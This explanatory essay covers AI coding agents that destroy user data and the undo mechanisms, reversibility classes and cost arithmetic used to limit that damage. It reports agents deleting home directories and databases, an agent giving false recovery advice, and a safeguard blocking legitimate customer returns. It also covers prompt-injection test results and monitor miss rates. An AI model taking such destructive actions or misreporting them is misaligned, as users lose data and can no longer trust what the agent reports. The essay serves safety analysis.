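Agents can also make things worse after an error. In a case from November 2025 that @IT summarises, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell treats an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another agent that wiped a user's files while trying to undo its own mistake. Replit's agent made recovery harder by giving false advice about it.

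Abdelwahab claims that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He gives no measurements, and there are exceptions among both people and agents. GitLab's engineers kept changing settings and deleting files for hours in response to a fault they had misunderstood. The agent in the junction case did stop, though little was left to protect by then. It told its user, "I broke something", and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* calls it surprisingly honest.

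### Why there is no accident rate

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents destroy data by accident. As with accidents caused by people and scripts, the public cases are mostly large or strange, and nobody has counted the deletions that went as intended.

Some reports are also wrong about which program deleted the files. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work from a project, then discovered that a tool the developer had built and left running was doing it.

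Companies' counts need similar caution. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, benefits if the problem looks common, because its series of agent "horror stories" promotes its own sandbox. OpenAI's count of "a handful of reports", which benefits the company by making the problem look rare, leaves out any users who lost files without contacting it. Neither company has an obvious reason to invent cases, and OpenAI's description of the cause is useful to anyone running Codex without a sandbox. But we can't use a collection of stories and a company's complaint log to work out whether an agent is more or less likely than a person to delete the wrong folder in a day's work.

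## Undo for AI agents: checkpoints, compensation and reversibility classes

After Replit's agent deleted the database, Jason Lemkin recovered it because Replit could restore an earlier state of the project. Several coding agents that run on the user's computer now have a similar feature, usually called checkpointing. It saves copies of files while the agent works, so the user can restore them if the agent breaks or loses something.

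### What a checkpoint saves

Claude Code creates a checkpoint whenever the user sends a message. Before the agent's editing tools change a file, the program saves a copy. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, picks one of their earlier messages, and chooses whether to restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, the program keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

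These checkpoints cover only changes the agent makes with its editing tools. Suppose the agent edits a sales summary and then runs `rm -r "Reports 2024"`. Rewinding restores the summary but not the folder, because Claude Code doesn't track what shell commands do to files. In accept-edits mode, `rm` also runs without an approval prompt, so neither a prompt nor a checkpoint protects the folder. The two cleanups that wiped developers' files in August and September 2026 ran as scripts, so this kind of checkpoint would have missed them too.

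Rewinding also doesn't restore most edits by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts. It can't reverse effects outside the computer either, such as an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic tells users to rely on permissions for databases, APIs and deployments, because the program can't checkpoint them.

When a user approves a file edit in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the program first saves a snapshot of all the project's files in a hidden Git repository separate from the user's own, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. The `/restore` command puts every file back, restores the conversation and proposes the same edit again. This should bring back "Reports 2024" even after a shell command deleted it, if an earlier snapshot contains it. Checkpointing is off by default. Individual subscribers lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini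 Code Assist consumer accounts*, though Google (2026) still offers it through paid API keys.

Cline, a coding agent for text editors, goes further and saves a snapshot after every tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* says the feature is on by default but can slow the agent down in very large projects.

| Program and command | When it saves | What restoring changes |
|---|---|---|
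| Claude Code, `/rewind` | At each user message | Files changed with the agent's editing tools |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Before each approved file edit | The whole project |
| Cline, Restore Files | After each edit or command | The whole project |

Commands with the same name can restore different things in different agents. Gemini CLI also has a `/rewind` command, which Google's *Rewind* says reverts only changes made by the agent's editing tools. In Kiro, another coding agent, `/rewind` returns to an earlier point in the conversation but leaves the files as they are, according to Kiro's *Rewind*. Someone who switches between agents could easily expect `/rewind` to restore files that it leaves unchanged.

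Checkpoints can also fail silently. Tabnine, whose coding agent has a similar feature, warns that if Git isn't installed, the program saves no checkpoints and shows no error. Checkpoints therefore need a test restore as much as Pixar's and GitLab's backups did.

Cline tells users that with checkpoints, the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", so they can let the agent run commands without approval and review the result at the end. This is roughly true for project files but false for a production database, which the agent's commands can also reach under the same setting. Dix and colleagues worried that people would take less care if they had undo, and Cline is advising its users to take less care.

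Users also have to decide whether to restore the conversation along with the files. If they do, the agent forgets what went wrong and may do it again. If they don't, the agent may act on changes that no longer exist, so Google suggests telling the model that the files are different. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the system restores the environment and the recent conversation but keeps a separate list of lessons. For example, it might keep "the tests need a running database" but drop "I have started the database". This raised the average success rate on three sets of long tasks by at most 6.57 percentage points.

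Such work is fairly unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it.

### Cancelling a booking

If an agent has booked a hotel room, restoring its files won't cancel the booking. That takes a compensating action, and a multi-step task may need several, performed in the right order.

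Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to organise compensation for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, often by locking the data until the transaction ends. If a transaction takes hours, anyone else who needs that data has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long transaction into short ones, each paired with a compensating transaction that can counteract its effect.

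Suppose an agent books a trip in three steps:

| Step | Compensating action | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Cancel the flight | €40 |
| Book a hotel | Cancel the room | Nothing |
| Book a car | Cancel the car | Nothing |

If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The traveller ends up with no bookings and €40 less. Cancelling doesn't reverse every effect of the bookings either, because another customer may have seen a full flight in the meantime and gone elsewhere. The method relies on each cancellation eventually succeeding, so the system has to retry any that fail.

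The order of the steps affects the cost. If cars are the hardest thing to find, the agent should book the car first and the flight last, so that it has nothing to cancel if no car is available. Any step that can't be compensated for, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, should come at the end for the same reason.

SagaLLM (Edward Chang and Longling Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that SagaLLM generates the compensating actions while it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Planning cancellations in advance is sensible, because the system may discover before it makes a booking that there is no way to cancel it. But a language model generates these actions, and if it misreads the refund terms, the cancellation may fail when the traveller needs it.

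STRATUS, by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. It groups its repairs into small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. A dedicated undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken so that it can reverse them. The system keeps or reverses each transaction based on a score of the fault's severity. This protects against repairs that visibly make things worse. It would protect less against a repair that deletes old records the service rarely uses, since the score might still improve.

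Both designs need a signal that something has gone wrong. If the agent books all three parts of the trip for the wrong week, every step succeeds and nothing triggers a cancellation. The deletion at PocketOS also succeeded in this sense, because Railway's API did what the agent requested.

### Five classes of action

An alternative is to check before each action whether anyone could undo it, and to take more care if not. Researchers first explored this with programs that learn by trial and error. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to reset their surroundings, which helped them avoid states they couldn't reliably leave. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) used a measure called relative reachability to penalise agents for cutting off states they could otherwise have reached.

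Agents that work through other people's software can't practise every action first, so someone has to describe the actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this:

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is no effect | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A further action makes it good at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
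| R3 | Only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | No | Never act without explicit permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS's database failed the second condition because Railway had a copy but Jer Crane couldn't restore it alone. A public post fails the third even if its author can delete it, because people may have read it.

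The class can depend on how the agent uses a tool, so the system also has rules about a command's details. It puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. A company can move some actions into R1 by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. The company has to provide the copying and restoring, because the classifier does neither.

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 of the tools in R0 and rated 115 of the other 203, or 57%, as irreversible. Anthropic's estimate that about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible is compatible with this, because an agent may use a harmless tool thousands of times and never use a dangerous one.

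MCP already covers some of this by letting developers label their tools as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (dealing with outside systems). Under the standard, programs should not trust these labels unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes and could compare them with the registry's ratings for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The labels implied a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33.

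Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of labels means "can be compensated for", so all 13 comparable R2 tools were rated wrongly. The more important disagreements are the 61 that would change whether the agent asks for approval. In 41 of them, the labels would have led to a prompt that the registry did not require. In the other 20, the agent would have gone ahead where the registry required approval, and 10 of those were tools labelled read-only but rated irreversible in the registry.

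We can't assume the registry is right in these cases. Its ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, only 75 kept their original class, while 67 moved higher and 6 moved lower. Agreement was lowest for R1, the class that lets an agent make changes without asking. Only one of the 31 tools originally in R1 stayed there.

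Some of these disagreements are about whether an outsider might notice a change, and the rules are unclear on this. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that either set of ratings is accurate, and they say independent reviewers still need to rate the tools.

### Whether the classes reduce prompting

One reason to sort actions by reversibility is that it might let an agent prompt less often without becoming more dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of 2,158 earlier runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Without rerunning the agents, they counted how often their gate, which requires approval for anything in R2 to R4, would have prompted.

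In the 1,209 runs without an attack on the agent, the gate would have issued 1,904 prompts. A much simpler rule, prompting before every change, would have issued 1,895, so the classes added nine prompts. The gate would have stopped more than a fifth of the agents' calls, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a prompt.

The recordings may be unusually unfavourable to the idea. Simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company accounted for 1,819 of the 1,904 prompts, and in every one of those runs the gate and the simpler rule produced the same number of prompts. Changes to a customer's order or booking are rarely easy to undo exactly. A coding agent that mostly edits files under version control might make many more R1 changes. Saving copies of files first should help with such work, but it removed only one prompt here because few of the harmless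 runs added text to a private file.

The remaining 949 runs contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that the agent reads. The attack worked in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those attacks to a particular action. The gate would have asked about all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but the extra 11 came from a separate feature that treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. When web visits counted as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks, the same as the simpler rule. It asked 1,891 times in the harmless runs, so sorting actions by reversibility saved four prompts out of 1,895 in this test.

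### When undo destroys a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier state can erase work that someone else has done in the meantime. Suppose a file lists sales of 40 in one paragraph and costs of 30 in another. An agent wrongly changes the sales to 400, and a colleague then corrects the costs to 35. If the user restores the version from before the agent's edit, the sales go back to 40, but the costs also go back to 30.

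A three-way merge can avoid this by comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The sales paragraph hasn't changed since the agent's edit, so the program restores "Sales: 40". The costs paragraph differs from the agent's version, so someone else must have changed it, and the program leaves "Costs: 35" alone. If the colleague had instead changed the agent's 400 to 410, the two edits would overlap, and a cautious program would stop and let a person decide. The same kind of conflict occurs with selective undo in a shared document.

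Waghmare and Sufi compared a three-way merge with two simpler methods, using four versions of a test file:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later edit kept, 4 of 4 |
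| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 | Left alone, 4 of 4 |

The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so these results show how the methods behave, but not how often people lose work this way. The edits also came one after another, and a merge might still lose something if a colleague saves the file while the program is restoring it.

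GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, has switched from one of these methods to another. In June 2026, GitHub warned that rewinding restored the entire workspace, including files the user had edited by hand, and deleted any new files. The user couldn't reverse this, because the program also deleted the chosen snapshot and every later one. By September, GitHub described a rewind that restores only files Copilot changed and skips any that have changed since. The old warning was still on the same page, so readers could easily be unsure which behaviour to expect.

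The newer method protects people's work but leaves the agent's error in any file that someone has since edited. The older method could also undo the effects of shell commands, which matters if the agent has deleted a folder. A program could undo those effects with less risk by saving the current state before it restores an earlier one, so that the user could reverse the restoration.

Restoring can also change or delete the wrong files. According to Anthropic, a rewind in Claude Code before version 2.1.216 could write to and delete files through links, which may point outside the project. A script that followed links destroyed the stock-options project in September 2026. Claude Code now skips linked files when it rewinds.

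Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in databases and in Git. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. A check that compared only the start and end states would have passed.

In Git, a commit records a version of a project, and a soft reset can undo the latest commit while keeping the files. This worked for ordinary commits, which the registry had put in R1. It failed when the user was in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. Git keeps a few files that record the unfinished merge, and the commit deletes them. The soft reset brought back the project's files but not these records. If the user then commits again, Git will record an ordinary change with no link to the other line of work.

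The reset also went wrong when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, because going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A program can prevent this by checking that the latest commit is the agent's before it resets.

The same action can be reversible in one program and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a plain form, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor disappeared in all three. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser itself may not be the cause. Still, a registry that gives "close tab" a single reversibility class will sometimes be wrong.

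### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to reverse each change before allowing it. A person first records which tools can reverse which others, with a confidence w between 0 and 1. If reversing an action loses something, such as a cancellation fee, they also set a loss between 0 and 1. Some reversals count only while a condition holds, and POLAR checks that condition against the current data.

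When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. An exact reversal with confidence w scores w, a reversal with a loss scores w × (1 − loss), and an action with no reversal scores 0. The sequence's overall score is the lowest score in it, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the agent may make the booking. With a loss of 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking.

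These numbers reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the entries. POLAR never tries out the reversal, and Kang and colleagues call the sequence it finds a hypothesis, with no guarantee that recovery would work.

They tested POLAR on the same kind of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six fairly small models and 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safeguard. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the scores of the two models that had done best without it. The largest loss in any of the 18 combinations was 0.24.

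The gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested one model with a version that counted only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools had an exact reversal, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. If an agent often makes changes it shouldn't, blocking nearly all of them will improve its score, and searching for ways to undo them may add nothing.

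In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests. With one model, it blocked returns 150 times. The test doesn't record whether each blocked action was harmful, but the lower scores suggest that many were legitimate. Users sometimes ask for actions that can't be undone, so a system that refuses all such actions can't do part of its job. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user instead, but they couldn't verify its results.

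For comparison, they ran a simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which scored higher than using no safeguard in 7 of the 18 combinations. This is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, because they hadn't checked that the simplified version behaved like the original, and the scores measure finished tasks, not prevented losses.

### Changing the instructions halfway

Reversibility also matters when the agent has made no error but the user changes their mind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies how much work an agent then has to throw away. It classifies actions as reversible, compensable, irreversible or idempotent, using the last term for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

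When new instructions arrive, Zhai and colleagues' program looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it where it can, and makes a new plan. They prove that this rollback point minimizes cost, but the proof depends on strong assumptions, including that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions and that going further back never lowers the cost.

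They compared this rule with the alternatives in simulated tasks such as planning an event, using the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs for each method. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5:

| What the agent does about the change | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Starts again from the beginning | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Rolls back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
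| Continues without rolling back | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 1.99 | 0 |

Rolling back to the point of conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and wasted far fewer steps. In one run, when the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, the agent kept eight steps and compensated for one. Although it saved steps, the method used about 17% more text than starting again.

The test was favourable because every change contradicted the first compensable step. Since the agent threw away less than one step on average, the change must usually have come before it had done much more work. A later change of mind would waste more. The rule can also cancel too much. If a traveller wants a different flight on the same day, the flight is the first conflict, so the program would also cancel the hotel and car booked after it, even though both still suit the trip and selective undo would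 keep them.

Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4. Each classification fits some emails. A correction almost completely fixes a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing for a customer whose medical records went to a stranger. The agent sends both emails with the same tool, so if actions are classified by tool alone, either the agent must ask permission to send trivial messages or a serious leak is treated as fixable.

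## Weighing a safeguard against the loss it prevents

Checking an agent's email before it goes out takes a few seconds whether it contains a meeting time or someone's medical records, but a mistake with the records would do far more harm. A simple calculation shows how large the possible loss must be to justify a safeguard.

### The break-even loss for a prompt

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss a harmful action causes if nobody stops it, c the loss from having to answer a prompt, and q the share of harmful actions that people catch when prompted. The expected loss, averaged over many similar actions, is pL without a safeguard and c + p(1 − q)L with a prompt. The prompt adds c every time and prevents an average loss of pqL, so it is worthwhile only if L is greater than c/(pq).

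Some agents already use a rule like this. *CASEL* (2026) describes a method that compares several ways of handling each action. For each option, it multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the severity of the consequences, then adds the cost of computing and of involving a person. It picks the option with the lowest total.

Suppose that a prompt takes 5 seconds of someone's time at $100 an hour, or about $0.14, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. Nobody knows the true rate, so that figure is only an assumption. The catch rates, except for the perfect reviewer's, come from Anthropic's study with planted commands:

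| Reviewer | Share caught (q) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | $1,400 |
| Early in a session | 17% | $8,200 |
| Average over the study | 13.6% | $10,200 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | $27,800 |

On these assumptions, if a harmful action would destroy a day's work, worth $800, prompting before every action wouldn't be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer. If it would destroy a year's work, prompting would be worthwhile even late in a long session.

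Prompting only for risky actions lowers the break-even loss far more than reading prompts carefully does. If all the harmful actions were among the roughly 0.8% of actions that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible, and a program prompted only for irreversible actions, one in every 80 prompts would be for a harmful action. The break-even loss at a catch rate of 17% would then fall from $8,200 to $65.

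When a second model reviews actions, much of the cost comes from false alarms. If each one takes a person a minute to sort out, and computing costs are left out, the break-even loss is about $80 at the miss and false-alarm rates that Anthropic published in March 2026. At the rates that Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests, it is about $17,400. The second figure is worse than the one for an average human reviewer, though nobody has measured how people would do on the same requests.

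*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) uses similar arithmetic to argue that people are right to ignore much security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, even advice that always prevents it is worth at most 0.98 seconds of each user's time per day. People who switch off an agent's confirmation prompts may likewise be choosing sensibly if they could easily rebuild everything the agent can reach.

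### How more prompts can catch fewer errors

The calculation treats q as fixed, but q tends to fall as people see more prompts. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) treats attention as a scarce resource, so every unnecessary prompt leaves less for the others.

Anthropic's catch rates allow a rough comparison. Suppose people catch 5% of harmful actions when a program prompts for everything, and 17% of those they see when it prompts rarely. Rare prompts then stop more harm if they cover more than about 30% of the harmful actions, because 17% of 30% is about 5%. They also take much less time to answer.

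*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires while checking 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the results show what would follow from it and aren't evidence about real people.

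People can also reduce q to zero by turning prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, which would help people save their attention for actions where L is large.

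Some engineers already ration their attention this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when an agent works on production systems. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes. A ban takes none of the user's attention, but it blocks the occasional deletion that someone wants.

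When to ask for confirmation also matters if one error spoils the steps after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice. Frequent checks take time, but if people check only at the end, they have to search the whole history for the first error, and the agent has to redo everything from that point. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In one five-step example, it schedules checks after steps 3 and 5.

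Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the extra checks. But Zhou and colleagues assumed in their model that people always recognise an error when they check and that the agent can redo any step. The model can therefore help people save time on recoverable work, but it provides little guidance on preventing permanent losses.

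### Undo and the time people take to notice

Undo has a cost s per action, such as storage, even if nothing goes wrong. An action is harmful with probability p, and causes a loss L if people can't recover from it. If they can recover from a share r of harmful actions, at a repair cost of k each, the expected cost per action is s + p[rk + (1 − r)L].

The share r depends on how soon people notice the error. Suppose they take 24 hours on average and are equally likely to notice in any hour that passes. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution, and a 48-hour recovery window saves 1 − e^(−48/24), or about 86%, of cases. The same formula gives much lower figures for errors that people notice later:

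| Average time to notice | 48-hour window | 7-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 7 days | 25% | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 6% | 21% | 63% | 86% |

The research that Brown cites found that people notice most errors immediately, so the average time to notice an error can mislead on its own. If people notice 80% of errors at once and take 30 days on average to notice the rest, the overall average is 6 days. A 48-hour window would then save 81% of cases, compared with 28% if the times followed an exponential distribution with the same average. Extending the window to 30 days would raise the share saved to 93%.

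Google's *Data Integrity*, a guide to how the company protects data, gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays before permanent deletion. In Google's experience, people notice most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days. But a study of 19 recovery efforts at Google found that the hardest cases involved gradual corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

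A soft-delete window has to be long enough for the owner to notice the deletion and finish restoring the data. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that restoring a billion objects can take four days. With a 7-day window, the owner would have about three days to notice the deletion.

Storing deleted data can be cheap. In an example from Google Cloud, a 7-day window adds 2.3% to the cost of storing a million gigabytes when 100,000 gigabytes are deleted in a month. A company with a similar pattern of deletions and a storage bill of $1,000 a month would pay an extra $23. If its agents take 1,000 actions a day, s is less than a tenth of a cent per action. With a repair cost of $50, undo pays for itself when L is greater than about $60, even if only 86% of errors are found in time.

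A prompt is harder to justify once undo is in place. For the 86% of errors that undo can reverse, the prompt saves only the repair cost, so its break-even loss rises from $8,200 to about $60,000. This supports Platt's and the Raskins' preference for undo in everyday work, as long as undo covers the action. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, although Dix and colleagues worried that undo would make people less careful.

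### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a trash folder and a backup each fail to save a file one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in 400. But if the backup always fails when the trash folder does, both will fail one time in 20, and the backup adds nothing. For example, PocketOS's recent backups were useless because they were on the same volume as its database.

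Safeguards can fail together for organizational reasons as well as technical ones. GitLab had several backup methods, but nobody was responsible for testing them. Late discovery can also defeat two safeguards at once. If a trash folder and a backup both keep files for 30 days, neither will help someone who notices a deletion after six weeks.

In Anthropic's study, the testers tended to miss the same planted commands as the classifier, perhaps because some looked harmless to both. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16. They caught only 6, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The combined protection was therefore weaker than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

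Google recommends keeping copies of data on different kinds of equipment because, for example, a fault in the software that controls disks is unlikely to damage tapes as well. When Gmail lost a large amount of user data in 2011 and its internal copies couldn't restore it, engineers recovered the data from tape.

### The cost of interruptions

Five seconds is probably too low an estimate for many prompts, because people often do other work while an agent runs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task separately. The delay could easily be the largest of the three, since an agent that asks a question just after its user leaves for lunch may wait an hour.

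People seem to resume their own work quickly. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* measured a delay of roughly half a second in a laboratory task, which would add only about a tenth to c. Interruptions may do more harm by causing errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven short steps and occasionally interrupted them to type two or four characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students lost their place, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error didn't increase.

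If a prompt raised the chance of a slip in someone's own work from 1% to 3%, and each slip took five minutes to fix, fixing the extra slips would take an average of six seconds per prompt. That is longer than the prompt itself takes, and including it would raise the break-even loss for a fresh reviewer from $8,200 to about $18,000. The increase in slips is probably smaller for someone reading the news than for someone following a procedure.

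Frequent interruptions can also slow people down on tasks that aren't interrupted. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, found that people resumed a task faster and more accurately when interruptions were common. But the group interrupted most often was slower than the other groups on uninterrupted tasks. Radović and colleagues suggest that this group was staying prepared for the next interruption. Measuring only the time spent on prompts would leave out this slowdown.

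### Data that has to be erased

A long recovery window can conflict with privacy. A company that keeps deleted data for 60 days can restore it for someone who deleted it by accident, but it also keeps the data of someone who wanted it gone.

EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many situations. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), this is one of the data protection rights people exercise most often. MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026) lists deleting data from backups among the main problems the board found. According to IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*, the Greek regulator surveyed 35 organisations and rated compliance overall as high, but found that they didn't always erase data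 from backup files.

Regulators may allow some copies of deleted data to remain for a while. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the UK's ICO, says the duty to erase covers backups, but lets data stay there until it is overwritten if the organisation puts it "beyond use" in the meantime. Google tells its cloud customers that deletion from active systems typically takes about two months, and that their data leaves long-term backups within 180 days.

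A company can reduce the conflict by using different windows for different deletions. A formal erasure request from someone whose identity the company has checked is less likely to be a mistake than a click on Delete, so p is lower and a shorter window makes sense. The identity check matters because, as Google points out, account hijackers commonly delete the owner's data.

Companies can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the person asks for erasure. This makes every copy of the data unreadable at once, including those in backups. But if someone destroys the wrong key and no copy of it exists, the data it protected can't be recovered from any backup.

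Pressure to erase data quickly can cause accidents. In February 2012, Google Music began using a redesigned program to remove songs that users had deleted. Google had sped up the deletion process to keep meeting its privacy requirements as the service grew, and this upset the timing between its stages. The new program wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. Nobody noticed until a user complained a month later, so a 48-hour recovery window would have expired long before then.

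Tape backups held 436,223 of the missing tracks. Most of the remaining 161,000 were purchased or promotional songs, which Google could replace from its store. The others were users' own uploads, so Google had the users' computers send them again.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

The formula gives one loss of $5 million the same weight as 5 million losses of $1, but a small company might survive only the small ones. Suppose one action in 100 million would destroy a company worth $5 million, and its agents take 1,000 actions a day. The expected loss is about $18,000 a year, while prompting for every action would cost about $51,000, so the formula doesn't justify the prompts even if the reviewer is perfect. The owners might reasonably pay for them anyway, as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

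*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a separate limit on the chance of an unacceptably severe loss. Applying this limit requires a credible estimate of a very small probability, which is hard to get from experience. After n actions without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A month of 30,000 uneventful actions therefore rules out only rates above one in 10,000. At 1,000 actions a day, it would take over 800 years to rule out a rate of one in 100 million. A backup that the agent can't reach is valuable partly because it reduces the size of the loss (L) even if the company has badly misjudged its probability (p).

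The formula also assumes that the person who puts effort into the safeguard would bear the full loss. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms and their customers suffered too. For a developer who would bear only 1% of a loss, reading prompts early in a session is worthwhile only if the total loss exceeds about $817,000. Herley similarly argued that bank customers had little reason to put effort into security because banks refunded most losses from online fraud.

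A software company can also add too many prompts because its users, rather than the company, spend the time answering them. It may also be able to blame users who click the wrong button. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* discusses a tax on using people's attention, so that whoever demands it would have to take the burden on users into account.
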